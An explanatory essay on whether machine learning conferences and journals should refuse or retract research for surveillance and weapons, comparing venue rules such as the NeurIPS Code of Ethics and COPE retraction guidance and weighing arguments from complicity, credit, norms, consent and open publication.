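# Should conferences and journals refuse AI research for surveillance and weapons?

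## What conferences and journals can refuse, and the rules they have now

Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, has uses in policing, espionage and war as well as in medicine and commerce. Methods for recognising faces, tracking people across cameras or steering drones often appear first in research papers, so the conferences and journals that select and publish those papers have some say over the work. Some researchers want them to refuse research done for surveillance agencies and weapons programmes, and to retract any they have already published. Others want such research published openly, with governments and funders setting the limits. A third group wants conferences and journals to judge each paper through ethics review.

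They are all arguing about gatekeeping, which is a venue's use of its power to accept, refuse, flag or withdraw work. The extent of that power depends first on how the field publishes.

### How the field publishes

Conference papers usually matter more than journal articles in machine learning, unlike in most sciences. The main general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). CVPR is the leading conference for computer vision, the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) cover language processing, and FAccT covers the fairness and accountability of computer systems. The field also has journals, but they publish fewer of its papers.

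CVPR received about 16,000 submissions in 2026, according to Robotics and Automation News' *CVPR 2026 fields 16000 paper submissions on technical advances in AI* (2026). ICLR received 19,809 for its 2026 conference and accepted 5,343 of them, about 27%, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*. Several other researchers review each paper, an area chair weighs their reports, and the program chairs, who run the selection, make the final decision. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

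Acceptance gives researchers credit, which employers, universities and funders treat as a sign of quality. CVPR lets job applicants list a paper that is still under review if they do so confidentially. ICLR uses past acceptances to limit submissions. For its 2027 conference, researchers with no accepted paper at a major venue may submit only one paper each if their co-authors also have none.

When a venue refuses a paper, the authors lose a line on their CVs, but a police force or an arms maker that wants the method can, in many cases, still read it. Anyone can post a preprint, a public version of a paper that needs no venue's approval, usually on the archive arXiv. NeurIPS (2026) permits this in its handbook for authors and reviewers, and so do ICLR and CVPR. After its decisions, ICLR also releases every submission with its authors' names, including the rejected and withdrawn ones.

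### The tools, from submission to retraction

A venue's first tool is desk rejection, in which the chairs reject a paper without a full review. They use it mostly for breaches of procedure. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, chairs can reject a single paper for its length, its formatting or a breach of anonymity, and can reject all of an author's submissions for collusion or neglected reviewing duties. Subject matter is not on the list, though ICML does not present the list as complete. ICLR desk-rejected 903 papers in 2026, a little under 5% of submissions.

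A reviewer can flag a paper for ethics review by a second set of reviewers. The form at NeurIPS has boxes for several kinds of concern, including "Safety and security" and "Human rights (including surveillance)". The ethics reviewers comment and the authors may answer, but the ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers to take obvious breaches straight to the area chair instead of ethics review, and one of its examples is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal.

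A conference can also accept a paper conditionally. The *Ethics FAQ* for ACL's 2021 conference says that authors must first resolve the ethical concerns. The ethics committee then rereads the paper on those points alone, and the paper may still be rejected. Bender (2024), describing the process to fellow linguists, added that the committee answers authors' questions while they revise, so the process resembles a negotiation.

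Program chairs can also reject a paper on ethical grounds, no matter how good the science is. NeurIPS reserves this for "extreme cases", and CVPR expects to do it "only in exceptional circumstances".

After publication, a conference or journal can correct errors that don't change a paper's conclusions. It can also issue an expression of concern, which warns readers that a paper is in doubt without retracting it, or a retraction, which is formal notice that they should no longer rely on it. NeurIPS can also investigate a breach of its ethics code at any time and revoke a paper's publication status, and ICLR reserves the right to refuse work that violates its code "at any point".

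The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, however, says in *Scientific Misconduct* that retracted articles should stay public and be clearly labelled. Retracting a paper on face recognition would therefore leave its method available and working as well as before.

A conference can also turn down a sponsor. ICLR's code of ethics covers sponsors as well as authors and speakers, but the only penalty it specifies is refusing scientific work. It has no procedure for returning a company's money.

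### Purpose, conduct and identity

Whichever tool a venue uses, it needs a reason, and most of the dispute is about which reasons count. The first is purpose, or what the paper is for. The second is conduct, or how the authors did the research, including whether the people in their data gave informed consent (agreed freely, knowing what the research was for). The third is identity, or who did the work or paid for it.

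Judging a paper by conduct, purpose or identity can lead to different decisions, as an invented example shows. A university team develops a way to recognise people by their walk. It films 300 adult volunteers, explains the project to each of them, pays them fairly and obtains approval from an ethics board. The paper's stated aim is to help police identify masked demonstrators across a city's cameras. The paper easily passes a test of conduct but fails one of purpose, at least for anyone who thinks a venue should not help the police to unmask a protest. A test of identity might depend on who funded the work. A grant from a national science fund would probably trouble nobody, but a grant from the interior ministry for the same method might trouble many.

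Each ground also requires different evidence. Reviewers can check conduct against consent procedures, approvals and the names of datasets, but they must judge purpose largely from what the authors write. Double-blind review hides identity. NeurIPS tells authors to leave acknowledgements out of a submission and forbids reviewers to look for names. A reviewer who wanted to refuse a paper because of its funder would normally have to break the rules to learn who the funder was.

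### What COPE accepts as grounds for retraction

For papers already published, the usual reference is the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises editors and publishers. The third version of its *Retraction guidelines*, issued in September 2025, describes retraction as a way to correct the literature and alert readers to findings they cannot rely on, "not to punish the authors". The editor decides whether to retract a paper, and the publisher may investigate and advise.

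Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the accepted grounds for retraction. Editors may retract a paper if there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, fabricated or misrepresented, or clear evidence of misconduct. Misconduct includes plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, compromised peer review, failure to disclose a major conflict of interest and "unethical research". Editors may also retract a paper whose authorship nobody can verify, or a review whose conclusions depend on work that has since needed correction or retraction.

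An editor can publish an expression of concern when the evidence is credible but inconclusive. COPE recommends one when settling the matter would take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The notice may remain permanently if nobody can resolve the doubt.

Conduct fits this scheme well. COPE's previous list (2020) also included related grounds, such as unauthorised use of data and serious legal problems over privacy. Editors do act on conduct, sometimes against many papers at once. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* reports that journals had issued 64 retractions and 270 expressions of concern over research from one French institute. In several of those cases, the authors had cited an ethics approval granted after the research or for a different study.

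Identity matters mainly when somebody has concealed it. Under the earlier wording, an undisclosed interest justified retraction only if the editor thought it would have unduly affected how reviewers and editors interpreted the work. If a paper's acknowledgements openly name a defence ministry, the editor has no grounds to act. Concealment also takes a long time to catch. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* covers 97 articles that received expressions of concern involving such conflicts, a median of 2,444 days (more than six and a half years) after publication.

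COPE's list of grounds for retraction has no separate entry for a study's purpose. A campaigner could argue that a tool built for persecution counts as "unethical research", however carefully its makers collected consent forms. The wording allows that reading, but it conflicts with COPE's account of what retraction is for. A harmful method may be reliable, and a notice telling readers not to rely on it would then be false.

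COPE writes mainly for journals, but conferences also use its guidance. FAccT (2026) follows its advice when discussing ethical concerns with authors, and ACL cites COPE as one of the models for its publication ethics policy. NeurIPS, by contrast, can revoke a paper for breaching its own code, which includes a rule about purpose.

### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors about the wider effects of their work and created a separate track for papers with ethics flags. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) acknowledged that the track had no public criteria and supplied some. The Code of Ethics followed in 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, who chaired the committee behind the code, called it an initial version that would change with the field.

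NeurIPS does not accept research whose "primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Almost no other clause in the Code is as firm.

The surveillance clause does not instruct chairs to refuse any work. Researchers "should consult" local laws before they collect or analyse surveillance data in bulk. Surveillance "should not" endanger anyone's well-being or be used to predict protected categories, which the 2026 handbook lists as gender, race, sexuality and the like. The clause mentions no agency, government or funder. Because its first requirement relies on national law, a team in a country that permits mass collection can meet it by checking that law.

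A separate clause on human rights comes closer. NeurIPS prohibits circulating research that builds on or facilitates illegal activity, and "strongly discourage[s]" work that could deny people privacy, free speech or liberty. The prohibition again depends on what is illegal, and discouraged work can still be accepted. The invented paper on recognising demonstrators by their walk might well be flagged under "Human rights (including surveillance)", and the program chairs could reject it as an extreme case, but the Code doesn't require them to.

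The weapons clause is firmer, but its wording makes it narrow. Because of the word "primary", a paper on tracking small, fast objects from a moving aircraft passes if the researchers test their method on birds and traffic, since its main goal is tracking. It passes even if a defence agency paid for the work and plans to use the method on armed drones. The word "lethality" leaves out much plainly military work, such as steering a vehicle when satellite signals fail, sorting intercepted messages or finding trucks in satellite photographs. Better targeting is a hard case, because researchers could sincerely say that they want fewer civilian deaths while making the weapon more effective against whoever it is aimed at.

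In practice, "goal" means the goal the authors state. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) reminds reviewers that they work blind and should consider what the authors have disclosed. When a harmful application is incidental to a paper's main contribution, it suggests replacing that application with another and noting the possible misuse. Its own "extreme example" is replacing the classification of people by ethnicity with the classification of birds, which removes the offensive demonstration but leaves the classifier in the paper.

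The clause's narrow wording is defensible. The 2023 guidelines note that most papers present general-purpose methods, and that real-world effects often build up across many papers and so can't be attributed to any one of them. Banning everything that could be used in a weapon would rule out object recognition and much of optimisation. A chair can quickly apply a ban limited to work aimed mainly at killing more effectively, but it will cover very few papers, because authors who want such a result can usually describe it as something else.

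NeurIPS expects papers on dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, to discuss the dual uses of their methods. If a paper doesn't, the area chair can ask for a revision or reject it "with encouragement to submit to another conference".

### The rules at other venues

NeurIPS is the only one of these venues that names a class of weapons research it refuses. Others have based their guidelines on NeurIPS texts without adopting such a rule. ICML's organisers say in *Research Ethics* that they adapted their guidelines from the NeurIPS Code, but on weapons they ask only for "a thoughtful discussion of the risks". ECCV, a European computer vision conference, traces its guidelines through CVPR's to the NeurIPS text of 2021, which is two years older than the Code. This may be why the vision conferences ask authors questions where NeurIPS now has a rule.

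ACL instead adopted the general code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in March 2020, according to NAACL, ACL's North American branch. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL conferences, publishes *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* for those who apply the code.

| Venue | Weapons | Surveillance | Funding disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Refuses work aimed primarily at lethality | Advice on law and use; a category for flags | Statement in the final version, covering 36 months |
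| ICML | Asks authors to discuss the risks | Points to European Union bans on certain systems | Conflicts go to the chairs at submission; statement in the final version |
| ICLR | No mention | No mention | Duty to report conflicts, including those arising from funding |
| CVPR | A possible impact to consider | A possible impact to consider, with examples | No rule in the author guidelines |
| ACL Rolling Review | Reviewers may raise dual use | Reviewers may raise dual use | General ACM duty to be open about conflicts |
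| FAccT | "Warfare" is a reason to flag | No mention by name; privacy and rights are reasons to flag | General ACM duty to be open about conflicts |

CVPR's rules matter most for surveillance, because so much of computer vision concerns finding and following people. Its examples of possible harm are more concrete than anything in the NeurIPS Code, and include predicting immigration status from bulk surveillance data and helping with criminal profiling. But CVPR only invites authors to consider such harms, and to discuss them where they could be significant. It is much stricter about conduct. Papers should generally avoid datasets that their creators have withdrawn, and CVPR gives DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M as examples. Authors who feel they must use one have to justify it in detail, and reviewers break the rules if they demand a comparison on one.

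ICML takes its strongest material on surveillance from the European Union's AI Act. It makes authors responsible for complying with the Act where it applies, and lists practices the Act bans, such as inferring people's race or politics from biometric data and building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built solely for scientific research, so it restricts less than it appears to. ICML also doesn't require authors to deal comprehensively with speculative misuse of general-purpose methods.

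ICLR's code is the vaguest and, read literally, gives the organisers the most discretion. If a system is meant to cause harm, those responsible must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified", a test that a weapons designer who believes in national defence would expect to pass. The organisers planned to review the code every year at first, but it is still dated August 2020. They may refuse any work that violates it, at any stage, so program chairs could use it to refuse a great deal of work or none, depending on how willing they are to enforce it.

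ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to base every objection on the code of ethics, not on national laws, whereas NeurIPS refers authors to those laws. ACL's advice to organisers limits ethics chairs to considering how authors did the research and excludes "future uses beyond what authors discuss". An author who doesn't mention a police application may therefore face less scrutiny than one who does. FAccT reviewers need only say that a concern such as warfare deserves expert attention, and the program chairs then decide whether the concern is real.

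The rules on funding serve readers more than reviewers. NeurIPS asks authors to list all third-party support for the work over the previous 36 months, including donated hardware and cloud computing, but this statement appears only in the final version, after the conference has accepted the paper. ICML collects financial conflicts at submission and shows them to the program chairs and the integrity chair. Reviewers see them only if the program chairs decide that some detail is relevant, and then without the authors' names. Neither conference lists any funder whose money would disqualify a paper. Under "Institutional Eligibility", the NeurIPS handbook has a single line referring authors to US State Department guidelines, which concern sanctions law rather than the NeurIPS Code.

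## The case for refusing and retracting this research

Under current rules, most venues could accept a paper on identifying members of a persecuted minority by their faces if its authors had sound approvals and discussed the risks. Yves Moreau, a professor of engineering at the University of Leuven in Belgium, thinks venues should reject such work. He studies patients' genomes, and since 2016 he has also pressed companies, journals and publishers over DNA profiling and, later, face recognition.

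He and other campaigners make four main arguments, about complicity, credit, norms and consent. The arguments rest on different premises, so a critic who shows that a refused method spreads anyway has answered only some of them.

### Complicity

The complicity argument has three premises. People who knowingly help with a serious wrong share the blame for it. Publishing a surveillance method helps those who will use it. And editors often know, or could easily find out, who those users are.

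Moreau explained his test for complicity in ChinaFile's *This Is Not Forensic Genetics Anymore. This Is Surveillance*, an interview about companies that sold DNA equipment to the police in Xinjiang. The government had detained around a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in that region of north-west China by 2019. Moreau asks whether the offence could have happened as it did without the contribution, and whether the contributor knew, or should have known, what would follow. A shopkeeper who sells a knife is not to blame if the buyer murders his wife with it a year later. The shopkeeper might be to blame if the buyer had burst in shouting that his wife was cheating on him and demanding the biggest knife in the shop.

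Moreau was discussing suppliers, but the point about knowledge easily applies to publishers too. In 2018 a Wiley journal published a study on recognising ethnicity from faces, for which researchers had taken more than 7,000 photographs of 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students. According to Coda Story, the editor-in-chief told critics that face recognition could have good and bad effects, and that neither the editors nor Wiley supported malicious uses. Moreau rejects this kind of defence in the Internet Health Report (2022). Several Chinese suppliers already sell products that they say can tag Uyghurs in video feeds, so an editor can hardly call that use unexpected.

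Springer Nature supported the best paper award at a 2018 biometrics conference in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, and published the proceedings. In one of the papers, researchers at China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, analysed ways to stop people from fooling police iris scans. The company told Coda Story that the conference was a platform for open discussion of all research. That might justify publishing the papers, but it's a poor reason to support an award for them.

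The other part of Moreau's test is harder to meet. Methods can spread through preprints, so a venue's acceptance is rarely essential, and Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had directly applied the Wiley study. A campaigner can reply that the test is too strict, because a shopkeeper who knows that a buyer plans to hurt someone is still responsible for selling him a knife, even if the shop next door sells the same one.

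On that view, taking part is itself wrong, so the argument holds even if refusal prevents no harm. But it then concerns only the venue's own conduct, which is a weaker reason to refuse than keeping somebody out of a camp. The argument also weakens as a paper becomes more general. Editors who publish a paper on tracking moving objects know that somebody will misuse it, but not who or how, and the same is true of most computer vision research.

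### Credit

If venues stop rewarding a kind of work with publication, fewer researchers will probably want to do it, even if existing methods remain available. Retraction removes the reward after publication, since the authors can no longer present the paper as sound.

Publication also gives the technique credibility. The Intercept (2021) described *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, which published DNA studies of Chinese minorities, as a minor journal that owed its respectability to the Wiley name. Just Mathematics Collective's *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* (2020) similarly supports a call for mathematicians to boycott work with the police, arguing in part that predictive algorithms give American policing "an unearned veneer of scientific legitimacy".

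In the same year, another group applied this reasoning to a single machine learning paper. On 5 May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a study, "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". In a press release, the university promised software that would help the police prevent crime by telling from a photograph of a face whether somebody was a criminal, "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias". It added that Springer would publish the paper in a book series. One of the main researchers was a former New York police officer. The university took the release down after harsh criticism and later reissued it unchanged, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*.

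Scholars and activists who had met on Twitter, calling themselves the Coalition for Critical Technology, wrote a reply in a shared document and published it as an open letter on 23 June. Two of the founders, Audrey Beard and Sonja Solomun, listed the letter's demands on Radical AI's podcast *Resistance Against the Tech to Prison Pipeline*. The coalition wanted Springer to drop the paper, publicly explain why, and acknowledge its part in circulating such claims. It also wanted publishers in general to refuse similar work in future.

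Solomun said the group had chosen publishing as one place to break a cycle. Publication makes it seem natural that faces reveal criminality, which raises demand for tools that detect it, and that demand encourages more research.

The Coalition also argued that better accuracy wouldn't make the work acceptable, though it would reduce the errors an ordinary reviewer might have worried about. For example, if 5 people in every 100 have a criminal record, and the software is right about 80% of those with a record and 80% of those without, it would correctly flag 4 of the 5 but wrongly flag 19 of the other 95.

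The Coalition objected to the records themselves, which show whom the police arrested and how judges ruled, not who broke the law. If people in two districts offend equally often but the police patrol only one heavily, the residents of that district will have more convictions. A model that predicted convictions perfectly would then rate them as more criminal, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce this pattern. The Coalition went further and called the category of criminality "itself" racially biased, in a passage that appears in Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*. If so, there are no correct labels for a model to learn. Beard therefore dismissed both better data and fairness metrics, which are numerical checks on how a model treats different groups.

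Collective Action in Tech (2020) counted 600 people supporting the letter, VentureBeat soon reported more than 1,000, and the total was 2,435 by the time of the podcast. They included statisticians, machine learning researchers, lawyers, sociologists, historians and anthropologists. Beard said that some senior academics and industry figures held back because they thought the claims might be valid in certain circumstances, and that most of the resistance came from computer scientists.

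Springer announced on Twitter on the day of the letter that it wouldn't publish the paper. Two days later it told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper. The authors had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer was to publish. The series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June, and the authors had heard on 22 June, a day before the letter came out. On this account the letter didn't stop the paper, although the criticism in May may have influenced the reviewers. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Springer kept the reasons for the rejection confidential. Beard and Solomun said that Springer had not fully met any of their demands.

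The Harrisburg paper was also unusually easy to refuse because its central claim was bad science, which reviewers can reject under any venue's normal rules. That reason would not apply to a system that identifies Uyghurs accurately, and the Coalition's point about faulty labels is a much weaker objection to such a system.

The argument from credit depends more on results than the other three do. Withholding credit makes sense only if people then do less of the work or buyers trust it less. Otherwise, the argument rests only on a feeling that the authors didn't deserve the publication. The argument is most plausible for academics who need papers to get jobs, and less so for police scientists, whose employers want the method whether or not a journal publishes it. Retraction also comes late. When *Human Genetics* retracted a study of DNA from nearly 38,000 men in China in December 2021, more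 than two dozen other papers had already used its findings, as Moreau noted in The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities*.

### Norms, and what military money teaches

Students learn what their field considers acceptable partly from what its leading venues accept. A refusal could therefore matter even if it stopped no papers, because it would show people choosing a research topic what their colleagues won't do. Moreau says that physicists had to reflect on the nuclear bomb, chemists on chemical weapons and doctors on the abuses of medicine, but computer scientists never acquired the habit. He told the Einstein Foundation (2023) that he teaches ethics to engineers himself because handing the subject to outsiders makes it look secondary.

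In 2021 he also warned the editorial board of *Human Genetics* that public trust in genetics would "rapidly crumble" if geneticists seemed to tolerate human rights abuses. A journal could protect that trust by refusing a paper, even if the police went on using the method.

There is little evidence that refusal changes norms. Beard recalled that at least one researcher who had done work like the Harrisburg study saw the Coalition's letter and admitted having been wrong. This is a single anecdote from an organiser, and the researcher was persuaded by a public argument rather than a rejection. Venues usually reject papers in private, so to change norms they would have to state their reasons openly, which Springer declined to do.

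Young researchers also learn from whoever pays them. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines how the US Department of Defense describes the work it wants from universities. The researchers gathered 7,187 documents from its calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, searched them by computer and read a selection closely, concentrating on AI.

Much of the department's university funding is for "basic research", or research without a specific application in mind. Many academics treat this as morally separate from work on weapons. Widder and colleagues argue that the label lets them avoid questions they would otherwise face. For example, a 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research with no products in view, but requires it to be "related to long-term national security needs". The fellowship is also meant to train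 students "for the defense workforce". When the Army Research Office invited work on laser sensing, it suggested that the results could help target field artillery. Another basic research programme is for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which an agency praises a technique, names an obstacle to using it in realistic conditions, and offers money to remove the obstacle. Solving the military's problem then becomes the next research topic. In 2021, for example, the department praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. The agencies also take up whatever methods are fashionable in universities, and Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment".

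The study demands that researchers who take military funding face up to their part in American military power. It doesn't ask conferences to refuse anything, but it does help the case for refusal. It suggests that funders are already teaching students that military work is normal, so students' views are being shaped even when a venue takes no position.

The main limitation of the study by Widder and colleagues is that they read the funding calls, but not the grants that followed or the papers that came out of them. A mathematician may put "battlefield" in a proposal to win the money and then prove the theorem she would have proved anyway. Widder and colleagues think that writing such proposals trains people to see problems as the military does, which is plausible but can't be shown from funding calls alone.

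The norms argument still holds even if refusing a given paper prevented no harm, because it depends on how refusals affect other people's later choices. If refusals never affected those choices either, they would only express disapproval, and the venue would have to rely on the argument from complicity again.

### Consent under coercion

Moreau told ChinaFile that people in Xinjiang could freely agree to a study of the genetics of a disease, though he would worry about later uses of the data. But for research that helps the police to identify people there, he calls free and informed consent "an oxymoron". Consent would be informed only if researchers told participants that the results could be used against them, their families or their ethnic group, and even then it wouldn't be free if they couldn't safely refuse.

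Signed consent forms and ethics committee approval therefore prove very little. Moreau has found studies approved by an ethics committee at the Ministry of Public Security's own forensic institute. He adds that consent is only one of several requirements. Researchers must also avoid foreseeable harm and share the burdens and rewards of the work fairly, and a journal may decline a study on those grounds even if an ethics committee approved it.

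Other campaigners apply the argument more widely. Szadziewski and Greve (2023), in *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*, objected to a survey of health and quality of life among 1,019 Uyghurs, who were interviewed in Xinjiang in 2021. All reportedly gave written consent, but the survey took place in a town run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body under American, British, Canadian and European sanctions. The Corps also oversees the university whose hospital approved the study. Szadziewski and Greve thought any reviewer should have been alarmed that the researchers found less depression and anxiety among the Uyghurs than an earlier study had found in another province.

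Moreau might have allowed a health study in principle. The objection here is partly scientific, because frightened people give answers they think are safe. Editors can act on a scientific objection more easily, since COPE accepts unreliable findings as grounds for retraction. Even so, the journal said it retracted the survey because the researchers had begun recruiting before they had proper ethical approval.

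Editors often prefer to give such reasons. *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025) cites uncertainty over whether Danish rules had required ethical approval. The editors of *Scientific Reports* came closer to Moreau's argument in a *Retraction Note* (2024) for Zhan, Adnan and colleagues' study of four populations in Xinjiang. They wrote that a police officer may have been on the team collecting blood, which could have compromised the participants' freedom to consent. Two of the study's authors disagreed with the retraction.

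Editors can check papers for possible signs of coercion. Moreau told Retraction Watch that more than 100 papers on the forensic genetics of Tibetan and Muslim minorities had at least one co-author from the Chinese police (*Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted*, 2020). *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (Lewis, 2024) reports that he also watches for blood blotted onto reference cards, a method that police forces favour.

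The consent argument doesn't depend on refusal preventing anything, since the wrong happened when researchers collected the data. Venues already refuse papers over conduct, so accepting the argument would require the smallest change to their rules. But it applies only to research on people who didn't freely consent. A paper on missile guidance has no participants, and researchers could build a Uyghur detector from photographs of Uyghurs in Germany who freely agreed to take part. Those volunteers couldn't consent on behalf of people in Xinjiang, but that objection is to the research's purpose rather than the researchers' conduct.

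### Hard cases

The complicity argument does not easily apply to research for defence, because helping people defend themselves is not complicity in a wrong. Widder and colleagues reply that the American military exaggerates its need. They cite the fact that the United States spent more on defence in 2023 than the next ten countries combined, and they would prefer the money to go to diplomacy and de-escalation. This is a reasonable reply to the Pentagon, but it does not address the case of a Ukrainian engineer working on ways to stop Russian drones. Russia could read the engineer's published paper too, but that is a reason to keep the work secret rather than to refuse it. A venue that acts on the complicity argument must therefore either oppose all military research or decide which countries are fighting justly, and program chairs have no special competence to judge that.

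Audits are a problem for any ban on surveillance as a research subject. Nature's 2020 editorial *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning* describes scientists who analyse the errors and biases of face recognition and campaign for regulation. They have to run the systems to criticise them. The Coalition objected to research that treats criminality as something a face can reveal, so it could welcome a paper exposing that mistake. It would find it harder to accept an audit showing that a police system often fails on dark-skinned women, because the manufacturer can use the results to build a system that recognises them better. By Beard's reasoning, that would only improve a tool of an unjust institution. Yet without the audit, the police might go on arresting the wrong people.

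The same problem arises with weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper at ICML, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research, working with military leaders and diplomats. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for technical knowledge to inform regulation. Researchers can't supply that knowledge without studying military systems. Widder and colleagues would probably not object to such study, since they recall with approval the scientific forums that grew up around nuclear disarmament. A venue could therefore refuse work meant to make weapons more effective and still accept work meant to limit them, but only if reviewers could tell the two apart, and a method for checking that an autonomous weapon reliably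 hits its intended target could serve either purpose.

The arguments for refusal are weakest for military-funded pure theory, the case that Widder and colleagues take most seriously. A theorem about optimisation involves no coerced participants. It has too many possible uses for a venue to foresee a particular wrong, and its authors earn credit for mathematics rather than for a weapon. A venue might still refuse the paper to set a norm, showing students that the source of their money matters, but it would then be rejecting sound and possibly harmless work to send a message. Refusing military-funded work would also affect some of the military's critics. Gururaja says in the acknowledgements of *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that military funding partially supports his work, though it did not pay for that study.

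## The case for publishing openly and leaving limits to governments and funders

Defenders of open publication want venues to select papers for scientific quality and let a legislature, funder, university or another body decide what people may do with the results. Program chairs who refuse a theorem because an army paid for it are making a judgement about defence that nobody appointed them to make.

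Few of these defenders of open publishing were writing about weapons or surveillance. Most of their arguments come from two wider disputes about harm. One began in 2020, when NeurIPS first required authors to describe the "broader impact" of their work, and the other in 2022, when the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* adopted guidance on harmful research. Some of their reasons for protecting unpopular findings don't apply to research on missile guidance systems.

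### What reviewers are qualified to judge

Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute for AI in Toronto, complained that the NeurIPS requirement would "lead to trivialization of important issues", according to VentureBeat. He thought researchers who specialise in ethics or social impact should handle such questions. NeurIPS divided the work in roughly that way, with a separate track for ethics flags. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*).

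Specialists in ethics may still know little about defence or policing. NeurIPS's 22 ethics reviewers in 2020 had expertise in fields such as AI policy, fairness and machine learning ethics, according to the conference's account, quoted in the Computational Complexity post *The Ethics Board* (2021). To judge a better way of tracking drones, they would need to know who was likely to use it, against whom and under what rules, but submissions contain very little of that information. The post's author, computer scientist Lance Fortnow, accepted that a breach of professional ethics could justify rejection, but he saw "a fine line" between that and rejecting papers because reviewers dislike the results or the questions.

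Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, makes a similar argument about journal editors in FIRE's *Nature Human Misbehavior*. He says they are "not qualified to decide on society's behalf" which research is harmful, because they can't foresee where it will lead. He prefers what he calls subsidiarity, in which professional bodies set general guidelines and leave most decisions to universities and individual researchers. Journals would check quality, and the research community would debate social harm.

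Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat that leaving social impact to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". A campaigner could add that a venue refusing a paper only decides what it will publish, as any publisher does, and sets no policy for the police. That is true, but acceptance at a few conferences can decide who gets a job, so their refusals have more effect than a small publisher's.

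Choosing papers also always involves values, because reviewers have to decide which problems are important as well as which proofs are correct. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) are wary of refusals based on harm, but they acknowledge in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that novelty, interest and even quality are often subjective criteria. Rauch goes further, saying that editors always consider social effects and should. He once urged a researcher to cut a book chapter that he thought would damage race relations, even if its evidence was sound.

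He answers that editors can try to be neutral without fully succeeding. This is a strong argument against a general test of social harm, which would let editors' politics influence their decisions much more. It is less convincing against a narrow rule such as the NeurIPS ban on work aimed primarily at lethality, because reviewers can apply that rule without agreeing on what a just society looks like.

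### Methods with many uses

Joe Redmon and Ali Farhadi created YOLO, a system for object detection. It draws labelled boxes around the things it recognises in an image, quickly enough to work on live video. It can be trained to recognise cyclists, tumours or soldiers, depending on the labelled examples it is given.

A venue that refused the YOLO paper because its method can detect soldiers would also be refusing a method that can detect cyclists. A legislature can forbid the police to scan a demonstration while allowing a carmaker to detect pedestrians with the same method. This is probably the best reason for limiting uses rather than papers.

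Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, applies similar reasoning to most of machine learning. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020), he describes learning algorithms as complex formulas that contain nothing about race or gender and can no more be racist than y = ax + b. He considers it absurd to demand a section on social goods and evils in a paper that only makes an algorithm faster.

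Domingos was writing about bias, but his argument applies equally to military uses of a faster algorithm. It doesn't apply to every paper, because researchers who train a model to sort photographs of faces into Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean have chosen a use for the formula. Domingos himself accepts that data can be biased.

Redmon knew as well as anyone how many uses object detection has, but he gave up computer vision research because he feared its effects. He also said that virtually no face recognition research would get published if people took its broader impact seriously. Defenders of open publication could agree and treat this as a reason against judging papers by their broader impact, since a ban that broad might also block the audits that reveal wrongful matches. Redmon's position requires judging that the bad uses of a whole field outweigh the good ones. That is easier to defend for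 face recognition than for object detection, and very hard to defend for optimisation.

### What outsiders learn from open papers

Yves Moreau's campaign against police genetics relies on published research. He could count the papers with co-authors from the Chinese police because journals had printed the authors' affiliations. If the journals had refused those papers, the police might still have collected the DNA, but he would have had less evidence of it. Outsiders also learned from the Ministry of Public Security's paper on iris scans how the police hoped to stop people from fooling their scanners.

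Other researchers can also use open methods to build defences. In 2020 a team at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that slightly alters people's photographs before they post them online. A face recognition system trained on the altered photographs learns the wrong features and fails to recognise the person in unaltered ones. The team developed Fawkes with publicly available face recognition models.

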